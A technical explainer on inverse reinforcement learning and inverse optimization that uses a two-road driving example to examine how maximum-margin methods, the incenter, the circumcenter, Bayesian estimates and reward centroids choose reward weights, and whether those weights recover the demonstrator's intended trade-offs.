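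### Different losses for the two roads

Let l_A and l_B be the losses for taking road A and road B, and let the trip that takes both have their sum. The shortest weights that satisfy the constraints make both gaps exactly equal to the losses:

w1 = 0.2·l_A + 0.4·l_B

w2 = 0.6·l_A + 0.2·l_B

| Loss for road A | Loss for road B | Chosen weights | A comfort point in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.33 |
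| 3 | 1 | (1, 2) | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | (1.4, 1.2) | 0.86 |
| 0.2 | 2.4 | (1, 0.6) | 0.6 |

The demonstrated trip is the single best one under all four weight vectors. But they lead to different choices at the junction described earlier, where a car can either save a minute or gain a comfort point. The car takes the comfortable road under the weights in the first two rows and the fast road under the others. The switch occurs when road B's loss is twice road A's.

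The demonstration allows a comfort point to be worth anything between 0.5 and 3 minutes, and a designer can get any value in that range by varying the ratio of the two losses. The loss therefore determines which value the car uses, even if the designer didn't intend it to. For example, choosing equal losses because they seem neutral sets the value at 1.33 minutes.

Without slack, multiplying both losses by the same number scales the weight vector but doesn't change its direction. With slack, the direction can change, because doubling every loss has the same effect on it as doubling λ. For example, with λ = 1, losses of 1 and 1 give weights of (0.6, 0.8), while losses of 2 and 2 give (1.1, 1.3), which lowers the value of a comfort point from 1.33 to 1.18 minutes.

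### Setting the loss to the true regret

The losses in the last row of the table recover the intended weights exactly. Each loss is the true regret of a road, meaning the value under w* that the driver would lose by taking it.

To see when this works, number the alternatives j = 1, 2, … and set each loss to L_j = w*·d_j. The intended weights then satisfy every constraint with equality, but shorter weights might satisfy them too. None do if w* is a nonnegative combination of the feature differences, w* = Σ_j α_j·d_j with every α_j ≥ 0. For any weights w that satisfy the constraints,

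w·w* = Σ_j α_j·(w·d_j) ≥ Σ_j α_j·(w*·d_j) = ‖w*‖²

Since w·w* can't exceed ‖w‖·‖w*‖, w must be at least as long as w*. The condition is also necessary. In the dual of the margin program, which Taskar and colleagues derive, each alternative has a nonnegative multiplier, and the chosen weights are the sum of the feature differences, each times its multiplier. The program can therefore return only vectors of this form.

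For the driver, w* = 0.56·d_A + 0.52·d_B, so the condition holds. It can fail when the demonstration contains too few choices. If the learner saw only the first junction, its only feature difference would be d_A = (−1, 2), and every answer would be a multiple of d_A. With the true regret of 0.2 as the loss, the program returns (−0.04, 0.08), which penalizes saving time. This is the nonnegative multiple of d_A closest to w*. In general, the program with this loss returns the nonnegative combination of feature differences closest to w*.

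However, computing the true regret requires the reward that the learner is trying to find. Anyone who knew both regrets could recover w* without a margin, by solving two equations in two unknowns. Exact recovery is therefore no evidence that a large margin finds the intended reward.

Still, the result suggests that a good loss should measure how bad each mistake would be for the driver. Only the ratio of the losses affects the direction of the weights, and the driver's ratio is 1 to 12. A driver who can't say how many minutes a comfort point is worth may still be able to say that road B would be a much worse mistake than road A. Even a rough ratio helps, since 1 to 6 gives 0.69 minutes per comfort point and 1 to 24 gives 0.55, both much closer to the true 0.6 than the 1.33 from equal losses.

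### Losses in use

Most losses used in practice measure how different two paths look on a map, which may have little to do with regret. The simplest is the 0/1 loss, which is 1 for any path that differs from the example. It doesn't fit maximum margin planning well because it isn't a sum over state-action pairs, so the planner can't add it to the map cell by cell. It also gives the weaker bound on the total loss mentioned earlier.

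The count of unshared states, those that only the planner visits, and its smoothed version are both sums over cells. In *Learning to Search*, Ratliff and colleagues smooth the count by letting the loss of a cell rise gradually with its distance from the example. Suppose it rises by 0.1 per cell of distance, up to 1. The losses for three alternative paths are then:

| Loss function | One step aside, then back | 50 cells alongside the example, one cell away | 50 cells in the next valley |
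|---|---|---|---|
| 0/1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Count of unshared states | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| Smoothed count | 0.1 | 5 | 50 |

The middle path shows why smoothing can help. Its features are probably almost the same as the example's. If they differ by 0.5 in a single feature, the plain count requires a weight of at least 100 on that feature to produce a gap of 50, while the smoothed count requires a weight of 10. A teacher who draws a path by hand may be one cell off for no reason, and the plain count would make the learner treat that error as a strong preference.

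Counting unshared states also differs from counting disagreements. If a driver leaves the example path once and takes ten cells to return, that is one disagreement but ten unshared states, so the required action gap at the point of departure is 10 instead of 1. At the two junctions, if road A covers three map cells and road B covers one, the count gives losses of 3 and 1, and the program returns (1, 2), which is further from the intended weights than (0.6, 0.8). The count gives road A the larger loss because it is longer on the map, although the driver's true regret is far larger for road B.

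Engineers can also tune the size of the margin. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) compares several methods for learning route preferences from recorded trips. For maximum margin planning, the engineers tried margins of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The margin's size matters more there than in the two-junction example because they started the linear weights within 2 percent of a hand-designed formula based on travel time, which fixes a scale for the rewards. With linear rewards, maximum margin planning matched 42.4 percent of car routes exactly, compared with 45.2 percent for maximum entropy IRL and 42.7 percent for the hand-designed formula. The learned methods differ in more than the margin, so the comparison doesn't show how much a better loss would have helped.

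### Adding the designer's own preferences

A designer who knows that some places are bad can build this knowledge into the loss. Ratliff and colleagues suggest marking certain state-action pairs as poor choices, so that the demonstrated path must outscore paths through them by a large margin. The self-driving planner that requires a larger margin over paths that collide uses the same idea.

Raising the loss for one place also affects choices elsewhere, because the program can only change the weights. If the designer triples the loss for road A, a comfort point becomes worth 2 minutes at every junction. This is sensible if road A is bad because it is uncomfortable. If the road is bad because of a pothole that no feature records, the designer has distorted the value of comfort to avoid one road.

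Ratliff and colleagues also propose measuring the size of the weights from a prior guess w0 instead of from zero, so that the program minimizes ‖w − w0‖. Even if the guess is perfect, the loss can cause the program to move the weights away from it. For example, let w0 be the intended weights, (1, 0.6), with a loss of 1 for each road. The gap of 0.2 at the first junction is too small, so the program moves the weights to (0.84, 0.92), where a comfort point is worth 1.10 minutes. If the guess is (5, 3), which has the same direction, the gap is already 1 and the weights stay where they are. The length of w0 therefore matters as well as its direction, and a designer needs to choose it with the units of the loss in mind.

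Constraining w is a more direct option. If the designer requires a comfort point to be worth at most one minute, so that w2 ≤ w1, the program with equal losses returns (1, 1), which is exactly on the designer's limit. In this case the demonstration only shows that the limit is feasible, and the loss pushes the weights to it.

### The Augmented Suboptimality Loss

Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues combine these choices in one general objective. Their setting is inverse optimization, in which an expert picks a decision x̂ from a set of feasible ones, such as a delivery route or a basket of goods. The Augmented Suboptimality Loss of a weight vector is, in terms of rewards,

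ℓ(w) = max over x of [ w·φ(x) − w·φ(x̂) + d(x̂, x) ]

Here d(x̂, x) is a distance between decisions and corresponds to L(π). "Loss" now refers to the whole expression, which training minimizes. The full objective averages this loss over the examples, adds a penalty on w, and restricts w to an allowed set. For instance, the penalty can measure the distance from a prior guess, and the allowed set can exclude negative weights. Maximum margin planning is the case with a Euclidean penalty, features that are linear in the decision, and a distance that counts mismatches. If d is the length of the feature difference, the version without slack gives the incenter, which is the consistent direction at the largest angle from the boundary.

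Without d, the expression reduces to the suboptimality loss, which measures how much better the best decision scores than the expert's under the learner's own weights. The learner can compute this loss but not true regret, which compares the same two decisions under the intended weights. The weakness of the suboptimality loss is that w = 0 makes it zero. Adding d removes this solution, because at w = 0 the loss equals the largest distance from the expert's decision to any feasible decision.

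Because of the added distance, weights that explain the expert perfectly can still have a positive loss. With a distance of 1 per wrong road, the driver's own weights (1, 0.6) have a loss of 0.8, because the gap at the first junction is only 0.2, less than the required 1. The weights (0.6, 0.8) have a loss of zero. Optimal decisions always have zero loss only if the best decision beats every other one by at least the distance between them. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues call this a strong assumption that fails in general, but they report that the method works well without it.

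In simulations testing this, an expert made ten yes-or-no decisions at a time to minimize a linear cost, with random noise in the costs for each training example. With Euclidean distance as d, the augmented loss produced estimates closer to the true costs than plain suboptimality did, and decisions on new problems closer to the expert's. The true costs were random, so the distance gave no information about them. The benefit probably came from keeping the weights away from ties, though the two methods also limited the size of the weights differently.

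Another experiment compared two ways of measuring the distance between decisions, each of which had six continuous parts and six yes-or-no parts. One distance covered all twelve parts, and the other covered only the yes-or-no parts. The full distance did slightly better, mainly with very few examples, but computing its results took 7,060 seconds, compared with 694 for the simpler one.

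## Which weights a large margin favors

A demonstration narrows the weights to a set consistent with it, and the margin criterion then picks one direction in that set. The choice depends on how the method measures the gaps. If the method divides each gap by the length of its feature difference, the criterion picks the set's incenter.

### The incenter

Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues define the incenter as the vector w for which the smallest angle to any vector outside the interior of the consistent set is as large as possible. The edges of the set are planes, each at right angles to some feature difference d_j. The angle θ_j between w and such a plane satisfies

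sin θ_j = w·d_j / (‖w‖·‖d_j‖)

For weights of length 1, the right side is the normalized gap. Maximizing the smallest angle is therefore the same as maximizing the smallest normalized gap, which is the normalized margin:

maximize r

subject to w·d_j ≥ r·‖d_j‖ for every alternative j, and ‖w‖ = 1

The requirement that the length be exactly 1 makes this program nonconvex. As with the raw margin, we can instead fix the required gap and minimize the length:

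minimize ‖w‖

subject to w·d_j ≥ ‖d_j‖ for every alternative j

This program is convex, and scaling its solution to unit length gives the incenter. The program has a solution only if the consistent set has an interior, so it has none for the coin-tossing driver, whose only consistent weights are multiples of (2, 1).

For the original driver, the program returns the weights (1.71, 1.97), under which a comfort point is worth 1.15 minutes. This vector points at 49.1 degrees, midway between the edges at 26.6 and 71.6 degrees. It is 22.5 degrees from each edge, so both normalized gaps equal the sine of 22.5 degrees, or 0.38.

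Maximizing the raw margin gave the weights (0.6, 0.8), which point at 53.1 degrees. They lie 26.6 degrees from the edge set by the first junction and 18.4 degrees from the edge set by the second. The feature difference is longer at the second junction (3.16 against 2.24), so each degree away from its edge adds more to the gap, and the weights can lie closer to that edge and still have a gap of 1.

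Measurement error gives another way to interpret the incenter. Suppose the learner's record of a normalized feature difference is off by an error vector u. The demonstrated choice ties with the alternative when u cancels the gap. The shortest such u points directly against w, and if w has length 1, the length of u equals the normalized gap. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues conclude that the incenter is the consistent direction that tolerates the largest error in the data.

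The same argument applies to the raw margin without the normalization. With the weights (0.6, 0.8), an error shorter than 1 in either d_A or d_B leaves the driver's choices unchanged. With the incenter, the limits are 0.86 for d_A and 1.21 for d_B. The raw margin therefore protects better against errors that are the same size everywhere, for example if every travel time could be off by half a minute, while the incenter protects better against errors that grow with the difference, for example if every travel time could be off by ten percent.

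Another advantage of the incenter is that it depends only on the consistent set, not on which alternatives are used to describe it. Suppose the driver also passed up a road that was 0.2 minutes slower and 0.1 comfort points worse than the one taken. This feature difference, (0.2, 0.1), is a combination of the other two with positive multipliers, so it rules out no further weights and the incenter stays the same. But the raw gap for the new road is small under any weights of length 1, so the raw margin criterion changes the weights to enlarge it, and the value of a comfort point falls from 1.33 minutes to 0.63. The incenter also stays the same however rarely the driver reaches the second junction, because the gap and the length of the feature difference shrink by the same factor.

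### Zero weights and wrong signs

As in maximum margin planning, any Euclidean limit makes the chosen weights a nonnegative combination of feature differences. Only the binding comparisons, whose gaps are exactly as large as the program requires, can have positive multipliers. For the driver,

(0.6, 0.8) = 0.6·d_A + 0.4·d_B

The trip that takes both road A and road B has a gap of 2, more than the required 1, so it does not affect the weights. With k features, k binding comparisons are always enough to express the weights, however long the demonstration is. The weights therefore depend only on the demonstrator's closest choices, as measured by those same weights.

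Maximizing the margin gives zero weight to any feature that never varies in the comparisons. Suppose the roads also have tolls, but the two roads at each junction always cost the same. The toll entry is then zero in every feature difference, so a nonzero toll weight would use up some of the permitted length without widening any gap. A car with the learned weights would pay any toll to save a second. The demonstration gives no evidence about tolls, but the learner still has to give them some weight, and a weight of zero means that the driver doesn't care about money.

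*Tight Generalization Bounds for Noiseless Inverse Optimization* (Fatemi, Maskan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the effect on later choices. An expert picks two numbers, a1 and a2, each between −1 and 1. The situation s is either 0 or 1, the features are a1, a2 and s·a2, and the intended weights are (1, −1, 2). The expert therefore picks (1, −1) when s = 0 and (1, 1) when s = 1. After seeing both situations, a learner that uses the incenter arrives at (1, −1, 2.41), close to the intended weights. If the learner has seen only s = 0, the third feature has always been zero, and the incenter is (1, −1, 0). When s = 1 comes up, the learner sets a2 to −1, the opposite of the expert's choice.

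A weight can also get the wrong sign. If the learner sees only the first junction, it returns a multiple of d_A = (−1, 2), which penalizes saving time. The driver accepted a slower road in exchange for comfort, but these weights reward both the slowness and the comfort. The intended weights (1, 0.6) also fit the choice, as does every other vector with w2 ≥ w1/2. The criterion selects (−1, 2) because penalizing saved time makes the gap between the two roads larger.

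More comparisons can correct the sign. At the second junction, the driver saved three minutes but gave up one comfort point, so no weight vector consistent with both choices has a negative weight on time. A designer who already knows that saving time is good can instead require nonnegative weights. With only the first junction, however, the answer is then (0, 1). The negative weight on time becomes zero, so time doesn't count.

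The units of the features matter too. When a single comparison determines the weights, multiplying a feature by c multiplies both its entry in d and its weight by c. Each original unit now counts as c new units, so the weight per original unit is multiplied by c². If the learner measures time in seconds, the first junction alone gives the weights (−60, 2), so the weight on time is −3,600 per minute instead of −1. Neu and Szepesvári tested Abbeel and Ng's max-margin method on ten-by-ten grids and found that mixing the features with a random matrix raised its average policy error from 0.047 to 0.070, though results varied widely between runs.

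With both junctions, measuring time in seconds instead of minutes does not change the trade-off that the raw margin selects. Two binding comparisons determine the two weights, and requiring both gaps to equal 1 means the same in either unit. The incenter does change, because it divides by lengths that depend on the units. With time in seconds, it makes a comfort point worth 0.86 minutes instead of 1.15.

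### Near-ties and clear-cut choices

Maximum-margin selection implies that the demonstrator found even the hardest choice as easy as the data allow. The driver's hardest choice was harder than that, because the intended weights lie 4.4 degrees from the edge where road A ties with the demonstrated road. The normalized gap at the intended weights is 0.08, about a fifth of the gap at the incenter.

Such near-ties are common. If the intended direction were equally likely to lie anywhere in the 45-degree wedge, it would be within 4.4 degrees of an edge about one time in five. Near-ties are more common when there are more features, because the consistent set has more edges. Suppose a demonstration shows only that ten features all have positive weights. The incenter makes the ten weights equal. For a direction drawn at random from the consistent set, the smallest normalized gap is on average about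 an eighth of the incenter's.

Ties are still worth avoiding, even if the demonstrator is nearly indifferent between some actions. In the example with two numbers, the weights (1, 0, 0) fit every possible demonstration, because the expert always sets a1 to 1. But these weights make every value of a2 equally good, so a learner using them may pick any value. Fatemi and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of error on a new problem. In the first, the expert's action is not among the learner's best actions. In the second, the learner picks a different action from the expert's, which can also happen when several actions tie.

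They bound the first kind of error for any method that picks its weights by minimizing a convex function over the consistent set, provided that the minimum is unique. The demonstrations have to be free of mistakes and independent of each other. With d features and T demonstrations, where T is more than 2(d + log(1/β)), the probability of an error on a new problem is at most

(2/T)·(d + log(1/β))

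with confidence 1 − β. For 10 features, 1,000 demonstrations and 95 percent confidence, the bound is 2.6 percent.

This bound doesn't depend on a large margin. The incenter helps because, with high probability, only one action is best under its weights. A bound of the same order, d/T, therefore applies to the second kind of error too. Fatemi and colleagues prove that no consistent method in the class they study can improve on that order. Weights far from the edges thus usually single out one action, but they reduce the number of demonstrations the learner needs by at most a constant factor.

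### The margin as a prior and a likelihood

Bayesian statistics offers another way to describe these preferences. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which says how probable each weight vector is before any demonstration. The likelihood says how probable the demonstration is under each weight vector. Multiplying the two gives the posterior, up to a constant. The weight vector at the peak of the posterior is the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. Since the logarithm of a product is a sum, the MAP estimate maximizes

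log likelihood + log prior

Many margin methods maximize a measure of fit minus a penalty on the weights, and the penalty corresponds to a prior over those weights. An L1 penalty corresponds to a Laplacian prior, which has a sharp peak at zero, and a penalty on squared Euclidean length corresponds to a Gaussian prior. Ramachandran and Amir state in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that when the policy is optimal and the learner knows all of it, Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate for a Laplacian prior.

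Choi and Kim, in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend this reading to several other methods. They assign a uniform prior to Ng and Russell's trajectory algorithm, and a Gaussian prior to maximum margin planning without its loss function. In both cases, the logarithm of the likelihood is based on

f(w) = w·μ_E − max_π w·μ(π)

This is the negative of the suboptimality loss, so it is zero for every weight vector consistent with the demonstration, including w = 0, and negative for all others. The likelihood therefore doesn't distinguish among consistent weights, and with a uniform prior they all tie for the maximum. With a Gaussian prior centered on zero, the MAP estimate is w = 0. The equivalence applies to how these methods measure fit, but not to the margin.

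We can put the margin back by using the actual objectives. Each method then has the following prior and likelihood factor:

| Method | Prior | Factor for the demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Ng and Russell's program for a known policy | Laplacian, cut off at Rmax | Grows exponentially with the sum of the gaps, zero if any gap is negative |
| Required gap of 1, smallest absolute sum | Laplacian | 1 if every gap is at least 1, otherwise 0 |
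| Required gap of 1, smallest Euclidean length | Gaussian | 1 if every gap is at least 1, otherwise 0 |
| Maximum margin planning | Gaussian | Shrinks exponentially with the shortfall from the loss-augmented margin |

A Gaussian prior with the same spread for every feature treats all directions alike. It favors clear-cut choices only when combined with a required gap of fixed size. In the driver's intended direction, the weights must reach (5, 3), a length of 5.8, to produce a gap of 1 at the first junction, while (0.6, 0.8) has a length of 1. Under a Gaussian prior with a standard deviation of 1 for each weight, (5, 3) is about 15 million times less probable. A driver for whom two roads are nearly tied would need large weights to meet the required gap, and the prior makes such weights very unlikely. If the required gap were 0.1, the ratio would be only 1.2, although the most probable direction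 would be the same.

The factors in the table are also poor models of how people choose. A likelihood must sum to 1 over all the trips the driver could have taken. With λ = 1 and a loss of 1 per wrong road, maximum margin planning's factors for the four possible trips sum to 0.54 at zero weights and 1.29 at (0.6, 0.8). The method therefore gives the second vector some credit that no proper probability model would. A MAP reading makes the method's preferences explicit, but it doesn't justify treating them as beliefs about the driver.

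Ramachandran and Amir instead give each action a proper probability. The demonstrator can choose poorly, but an action's probability grows exponentially with its value. At a junction with two roads, the probability of the demonstrated road is 1/(1 + e^(−αG)), where G is the gap and α expresses confidence in the demonstrator. With α = 1, widening the gap from 0 to 1 raises this probability from 50 to 73 percent, but widening it from 4 to 5 raises it only from 98.2 to 99.3 percent. Further widening soon adds little, whereas in Ng and Russell's sum every extra unit of gap counts equally.

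The user also chooses how to balance the prior against the likelihood, just as they choose λ in maximum margin planning. Choi and Kim (2014), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put further priors on the parameters that control this balance, so the learner can estimate the demonstrator's reliability from the data.

### The posterior mean

Ramachandran and Amir recommend summarizing the posterior by its mean rather than its peak, because the mean minimizes the expected squared error in the reward. They also prove that the optimal policy for the mean reward has the highest expected value under the posterior. This is because the value of a fixed policy is w·μ(π), so its average over the posterior is the dot product of the mean weight vector and μ(π).

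If the prior over the driver's weights is uniform, with each entry between −1 and 1, and the likelihood only excludes weights that don't fit the demonstrations, the posterior mean is (0.54, 0.60). At these weights, a comfort point is worth 1.10 minutes, close to the 1.15 at the incenter.

If the learner has seen only the first junction, the posterior mean is (−0.17, 0.46). Like the margin criterion, it gives saving time a negative weight, because the prior allows negative weights and the single choice makes them more likely. If the designer restricts the weights to between 0 and 1, the mean becomes (0.44, 0.61), which gives saving time a substantial positive weight, whereas the margin criterion gives it zero. The results differ because a maximum often lies on the edge of the permitted region, while an average can lie there only if the whole posterior does.

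Choi and Kim object that the posterior mean can contradict the demonstration. In their example, five states form a chain. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other always returns to the leftmost state. The rewards are 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end and 0 in between, so with a discount factor of 0.9 it is best to keep trying to move right. The learner sees the correct action in every state and has to estimate only the two end rewards. Even with Gaussian priors centered on the true values, the optimal policy for the posterior mean wrongly chooses the return action in the leftmost state. With a uniform prior, it also does so in the next state. The MAP estimate gives the correct policy in both cases.

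This can happen because the likelihood allows for mistakes, so rewards that contradict the demonstration keep some probability and influence the mean. If the likelihood excluded them entirely, the mean would always be consistent, because the consistent set is convex. The example therefore doesn't refute the result about acting under uncertainty. If the demonstrator really does make mistakes at the assumed rate, contradicting a demonstrated action can be the better choice. If the demonstrator is known to be optimal, the likelihood is wrong, and the MAP estimate is less sensitive to that error in this example. But Ramachandran and Amir object to the MAP estimate because the posterior usually has several peaks, and a single peak may not represent it well.

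Inverse optimization traditionally uses a simpler rule. According to Chan and colleagues, the most common method is to choose, from the weight vectors that fit the demonstration, the one closest to a prior estimate. An estimate that already fits stays the same, so a perfect estimate of (1, 0.6) would be kept, unlike in maximum margin planning. If the estimate doesn't fit, the rule chooses a vector on the edge of the set that does. An estimate of (1, 0.25) would become (0.9, 0.45), for which road A ties with the demonstrated road.

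### The circumcenter

A designer may care most about how badly the learned weights could fail on a new problem. Besbes, Fonseca and Lobel (2021), in *Contextual Inverse Optimization*, measure failure by the regret from acting on those weights. They consider problems in which the intended weights have length 1 and no feature difference is longer than 1.

Suppose the learner prefers an option that is worse under the intended weights w*, and let d be the features of the best option minus those of the learner's choice. Then w·d ≤ 0 for the learned weights w, and the regret is w*·d. If the angle θ between w and w* is less than 90 degrees, the regret is at most sin θ. It reaches this value when d has length 1 and is perpendicular to w, in the plane that contains both weight vectors. If θ is 90 degrees or more, the regret can reach its maximum of 1.

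The safest choice is therefore the direction whose largest angle to any consistent direction is as small as possible. Besbes and colleagues call it the circumcenter and prove that no other policy can guarantee a lower worst-case regret from the size of that angle alone. For the driver, the circumcenter is the middle of the wedge, at 49.1 degrees, and its worst-case regret is sin 22.5° = 0.38. The direction that maximizes the raw margin is 26.6 degrees from the far edge, so its worst-case regret is 0.45. If the learner has seen only the first junction, the consistent set is half the plane, and no choice of weights guarantees a regret below 1.

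With two features, the incenter and the circumcenter are the same direction whenever the consistent set is a wedge. With three or more, they can differ. In the example where an expert picks two numbers, the incenter after both situations is (1, −1, 2.41) and the circumcenter is (1, −0.41, 1). The incenter is 5 degrees from the intended weights and the circumcenter is 19 degrees away, though both lead to the expert's choices in both situations. The circumcenter could be closer for other intended weights in the same consistent set, because it minimizes the largest angle to any weights in that set.

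Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues describe the circumcenter as guarding against an opponent who chooses the intended weights, and the incenter as guarding against one who tampers with the data. They also show that the circumcenter is much harder to compute. Even finding the consistent direction furthest from a given w means maximizing a quadratic function over a polytope, which is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. The incenter requires only a convex program. For a similar reason, it is easy to find the largest ball inside a region bounded by planes but hard to find the smallest ball that contains the region.

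The circumcenter can also lie on the edge of the consistent set, just as the center of the smallest circle around an obtuse triangle lies on its longest side. Besbes and colleagues show that total regret can then grow in proportion to the number of problems if the learner recomputes its weights after seeing the expert's choice on each one. An adversary can keep offering two options that nearly tie under the learner's weights. The learner picks the wrong one each time, and the expert's choice removes only a thin slice of the consistent set. Besbes and colleagues instead enclose the consistent set in an ellipsoidal cone and use the center of that cone, which makes total regret grow only with the logarithm of the number of problems.

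### Reward centroids

In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) look for a reward to use in a new environment, where the expert's policy may no longer work. They consider planning with an arbitrary reward that fits too optimistic, and planning for the worst one potentially too cautious. Like Ramachandran and Amir, they average over the rewards that fit, but with a different prior.

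Their reason is that a prior that looks neutral about rewards may not be neutral about behavior. In the driver example, if all directions of the weights are equally likely, the demonstrated trip is optimal for an eighth of them, and the trip that takes only road A is optimal for three eighths. The learner therefore treats the road A trip as three times as likely as the demonstrated one before any demonstrations. Lazzati and Metelli prove that the uniform prior over rewards between −1 and 1 can have the same kind of bias. They replace it with a uniform prior over rewards that keep the optimal values and the losses from taking other actions within certain limits. With the right limits, every deterministic policy is equally likely.

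They use a separate reward for each state-action pair. If the expert acts optimally, the average of the rewards that fit is 1 for the demonstrated action in each state the expert visits and 0 for every other action there. In states that don't appear in the data, their algorithm gives every action the same reward, 1 divided by the number of actions. At the two junctions, the driver's chosen roads would each have a reward of 1, and roads A and B would each have 0.

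Computing this reward requires only a list of the states and actions in the demonstrations, not a model of the original environment. It also takes little data if the expert is deterministic. Suppose the expert visits 20 states in all and reaches each in at least half of the trajectories. Then 12 trajectories, if they are long enough, give the exact centroid with 95 percent confidence.

However, the centroid transfers the expert's actions but not the reasons for them. In one simulation on a ten-by-ten grid, the expert moved right for a few steps and stopped. The new environment reversed the arrow actions, so the action for moving right moved the agent left. The policy planned with the centroid tried to repeat the expert's actions in the states where the expert had taken them. This makes sense if the expert cared about the actions themselves, but not if the expert wanted to reach a particular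 cell. In the driver's case, the centroid couldn't guide a choice between saving a minute and gaining a comfort point at a new junction, because it has no weights for time and comfort. The margin methods would give an answer, but its quality would depend on the weights they happened to select.

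## Whether a large margin tracks the intended reward

Learned weights can succeed by reproducing the demonstrated behavior, by lying close to the intended weights w*, or by producing good behavior in a new environment. Experiments on margin methods usually measure only one or two of these, and weights that do well on one can do badly on another.

### Three tests

To test whether the learned weights reproduce the demonstrated behavior, an experimenter plans with them in the original environment, or in similar ones, and compares the result with demonstrations. This is the easiest test to run because it doesn't require knowing w*.

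Experimenters usually measure how close w is to w* by the angle or distance between them after scaling both to length 1. This requires knowing w*, so most of these tests are simulations. The result also depends on the features' units, so a small angle means little unless the features have comparable scales. For the driver, maximizing the raw margin gives (0.6, 0.8), which is 22.2 degrees from w* = (1, 0.6). If the learner measured time in seconds, the same two rewards would be only 0.9 degrees apart, although a comfort point would still be worth 1.33 minutes under the first and 0.6 minutes under the second.

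To test performance in a new environment, the experimenter plans with w there and measures the value lost under w*:

regret = max over π of w*·μ′(π) − w*·μ′(π̂)

Here μ′ stands for feature expectations in the new environment, and π̂ is the policy planned with the learned weights. Lazzati and Metelli use this difference to define what it means to generalize an expert's behavior. In their version, the new environment may also limit the cost the policy can incur.

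The next table shows the results of all three tests for four weight vectors. The last column gives the value lost at a new junction, where the driver can save four minutes or gain four comfort points.

| Weights | Demonstrated roads reproduced | Angle from w* | Loss at the new junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8), raw margin | Both | 22.2° | 1.6 |
| (0.66, 0.76), incenter | Both | 18.1° | 1.6 |
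| (1, 0.9) | Both | 11.0° | 0 |
| (1, 0.45) | Only the second | 6.7° | 0 |

The weights (1, 0.45) are the closest to w*, but they are the only ones that fail to reproduce the demonstration. A car using them would take road A at the first junction, which the driver did not do. Under w*, that mistake lowers the reward by 0.2, an eighth of what the two margin choices lose at the new junction.

### A junction the demonstration doesn't settle

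The new junction offers the earlier choice between a minute and a comfort point, at four times the size. The features of its two roads are:

X = (4, 0), Y = (0, 4)

Under the intended weights, X is worth 4 and Y is worth 2.4, so the driver takes X. Under (0.6, 0.8), X is worth 2.4 and Y is worth 3.2, so the car takes Y and loses 4 − 2.4 = 1.6 as measured by the intended weights. The incenter also leads the car to take Y.

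The learned weights fit the original choices, but those choices show only that a comfort point is worth between 0.5 and 3 minutes. Under all consistent weights, a faster road scores higher if it saves more than three minutes for each comfort point it gives up, and lower if it saves less than half a minute. Between those limits, the result depends on how the learner chose among the consistent weights. The driver switches to the faster road at 0.6 minutes per comfort point, but the car, using the raw margin's weights, switches at 1.33. It therefore chooses the wrong road at every rate in between, including the one minute per comfort point offered at the new junction.

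The same reasoning works with any number of features. Let e be the features of one new option minus those of another. If e is a nonnegative combination of the feature differences in the demonstration, the first option is at least as good under all consistent weights. If −e is such a combination, the second option is at least as good under all of them. Otherwise, some consistent weights favor one option and some favor the other. For X and Y, e = (4, −4) = −1.6·d_A + 0.8·d_B. The multipliers have opposite signs, so the demonstration doesn't determine which is better. The car can run this check with a linear program before it acts, without knowing w*.

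How often the car errs depends on which choices it faces. If e is equally likely to point in any direction, the probability that two weight vectors rank the roads differently is the angle between them divided by 180 degrees. For (0.6, 0.8) and w*, this is about one choice in eight. In half of these random choices, one road is better on both features and the car chooses it. Among the rest, the car errs about one time in four.

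A change in the transition probabilities can cause the same kind of failure. It changes the feature expectations of every policy, so the learner faces trade-offs the demonstrator may never have had to make.

### Why a larger margin can mean more ambiguity

The maximum normalized margin measures how much room the demonstration leaves for different weights, so a large margin does not indicate confidence in the recovered reward. With two features, the maximum is the sine of half the angle of the wedge of weights that fit the demonstration.

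Suppose the learner sees the driver's choices one at a time, ending with the choice of X over Y:

| Choices seen | Consistent directions | Normalized margin | Incenter | Angle from w* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First junction | 26.6° to 206.6° | 1 | 116.6° | 85.6° |
| Both original junctions | 26.6° to 71.6° | 0.383 | 49.1° | 18.1° |
| Both junctions, and X over Y | 26.6° to 45° | 0.160 | 35.8° | 4.8° |

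The margin is at its largest possible value, 1, after the first choice, when the learner has the least information and its weights penalize saving time. The third choice cuts the margin by more than half but brings the weights much closer to the intended ones. They now value a comfort point at 0.72 minutes instead of 1.15. The raw margin also falls, from 2.24 after the first choice to 1 after the second and 0.51 after the third.

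Adding demonstrations from a consistent demonstrator can never raise either margin. For any fixed weights, each added demonstration either lowers the smallest gap or leaves it unchanged, so the best achievable smallest gap can't rise.

A large normalized margin guarantees that the weights are uncertain. If the margin is sin θ, a circular cone with half-angle θ around the incenter fits inside the consistent set, so any weights the learner picks are at least θ away from some consistent direction. With a margin of 0.383, the learner can't rule out an error of 22.5 degrees. Under the assumptions of Besbes and colleagues' regret bound, the worst-case regret of any choice of weights is at least the normalized margin.

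A small margin does not guarantee that the demonstrations determine the reward weights precisely. Suppose a long demonstration shows that a comfort point is worth between 0.58 and 0.62 minutes, but the roads at each junction always have the same toll. The normalized margin is then only 0.015, yet the weight on tolls could be anything. The margin measures the width of the consistent set in its narrowest direction, not how far the set extends in others.

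A new demonstration can also move the chosen weights further from w*. If, after the two original junctions, the driver accepts a road that is 0.58 minutes slower and one comfort point better, the lower edge of the wedge rises to 30.1 degrees. The margin falls to 0.354, and the incenter moves to 50.8 degrees, slightly further from w* than before, because the new choice removed weights on the same side of the incenter as w*.

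The usual intuition about margins comes from classification, where a support vector machine that separates many examples by a wide margin will probably also classify new examples from the same source correctly. The same reasoning applies to reproducing the demonstrated behavior, and Komanduru and Honorio's sample bound is smaller when a larger margin is available. It doesn't apply to identifying the reward, because a demonstrator who has faced only easy choices is easy to imitate but reveals little about how they would make a hard one.

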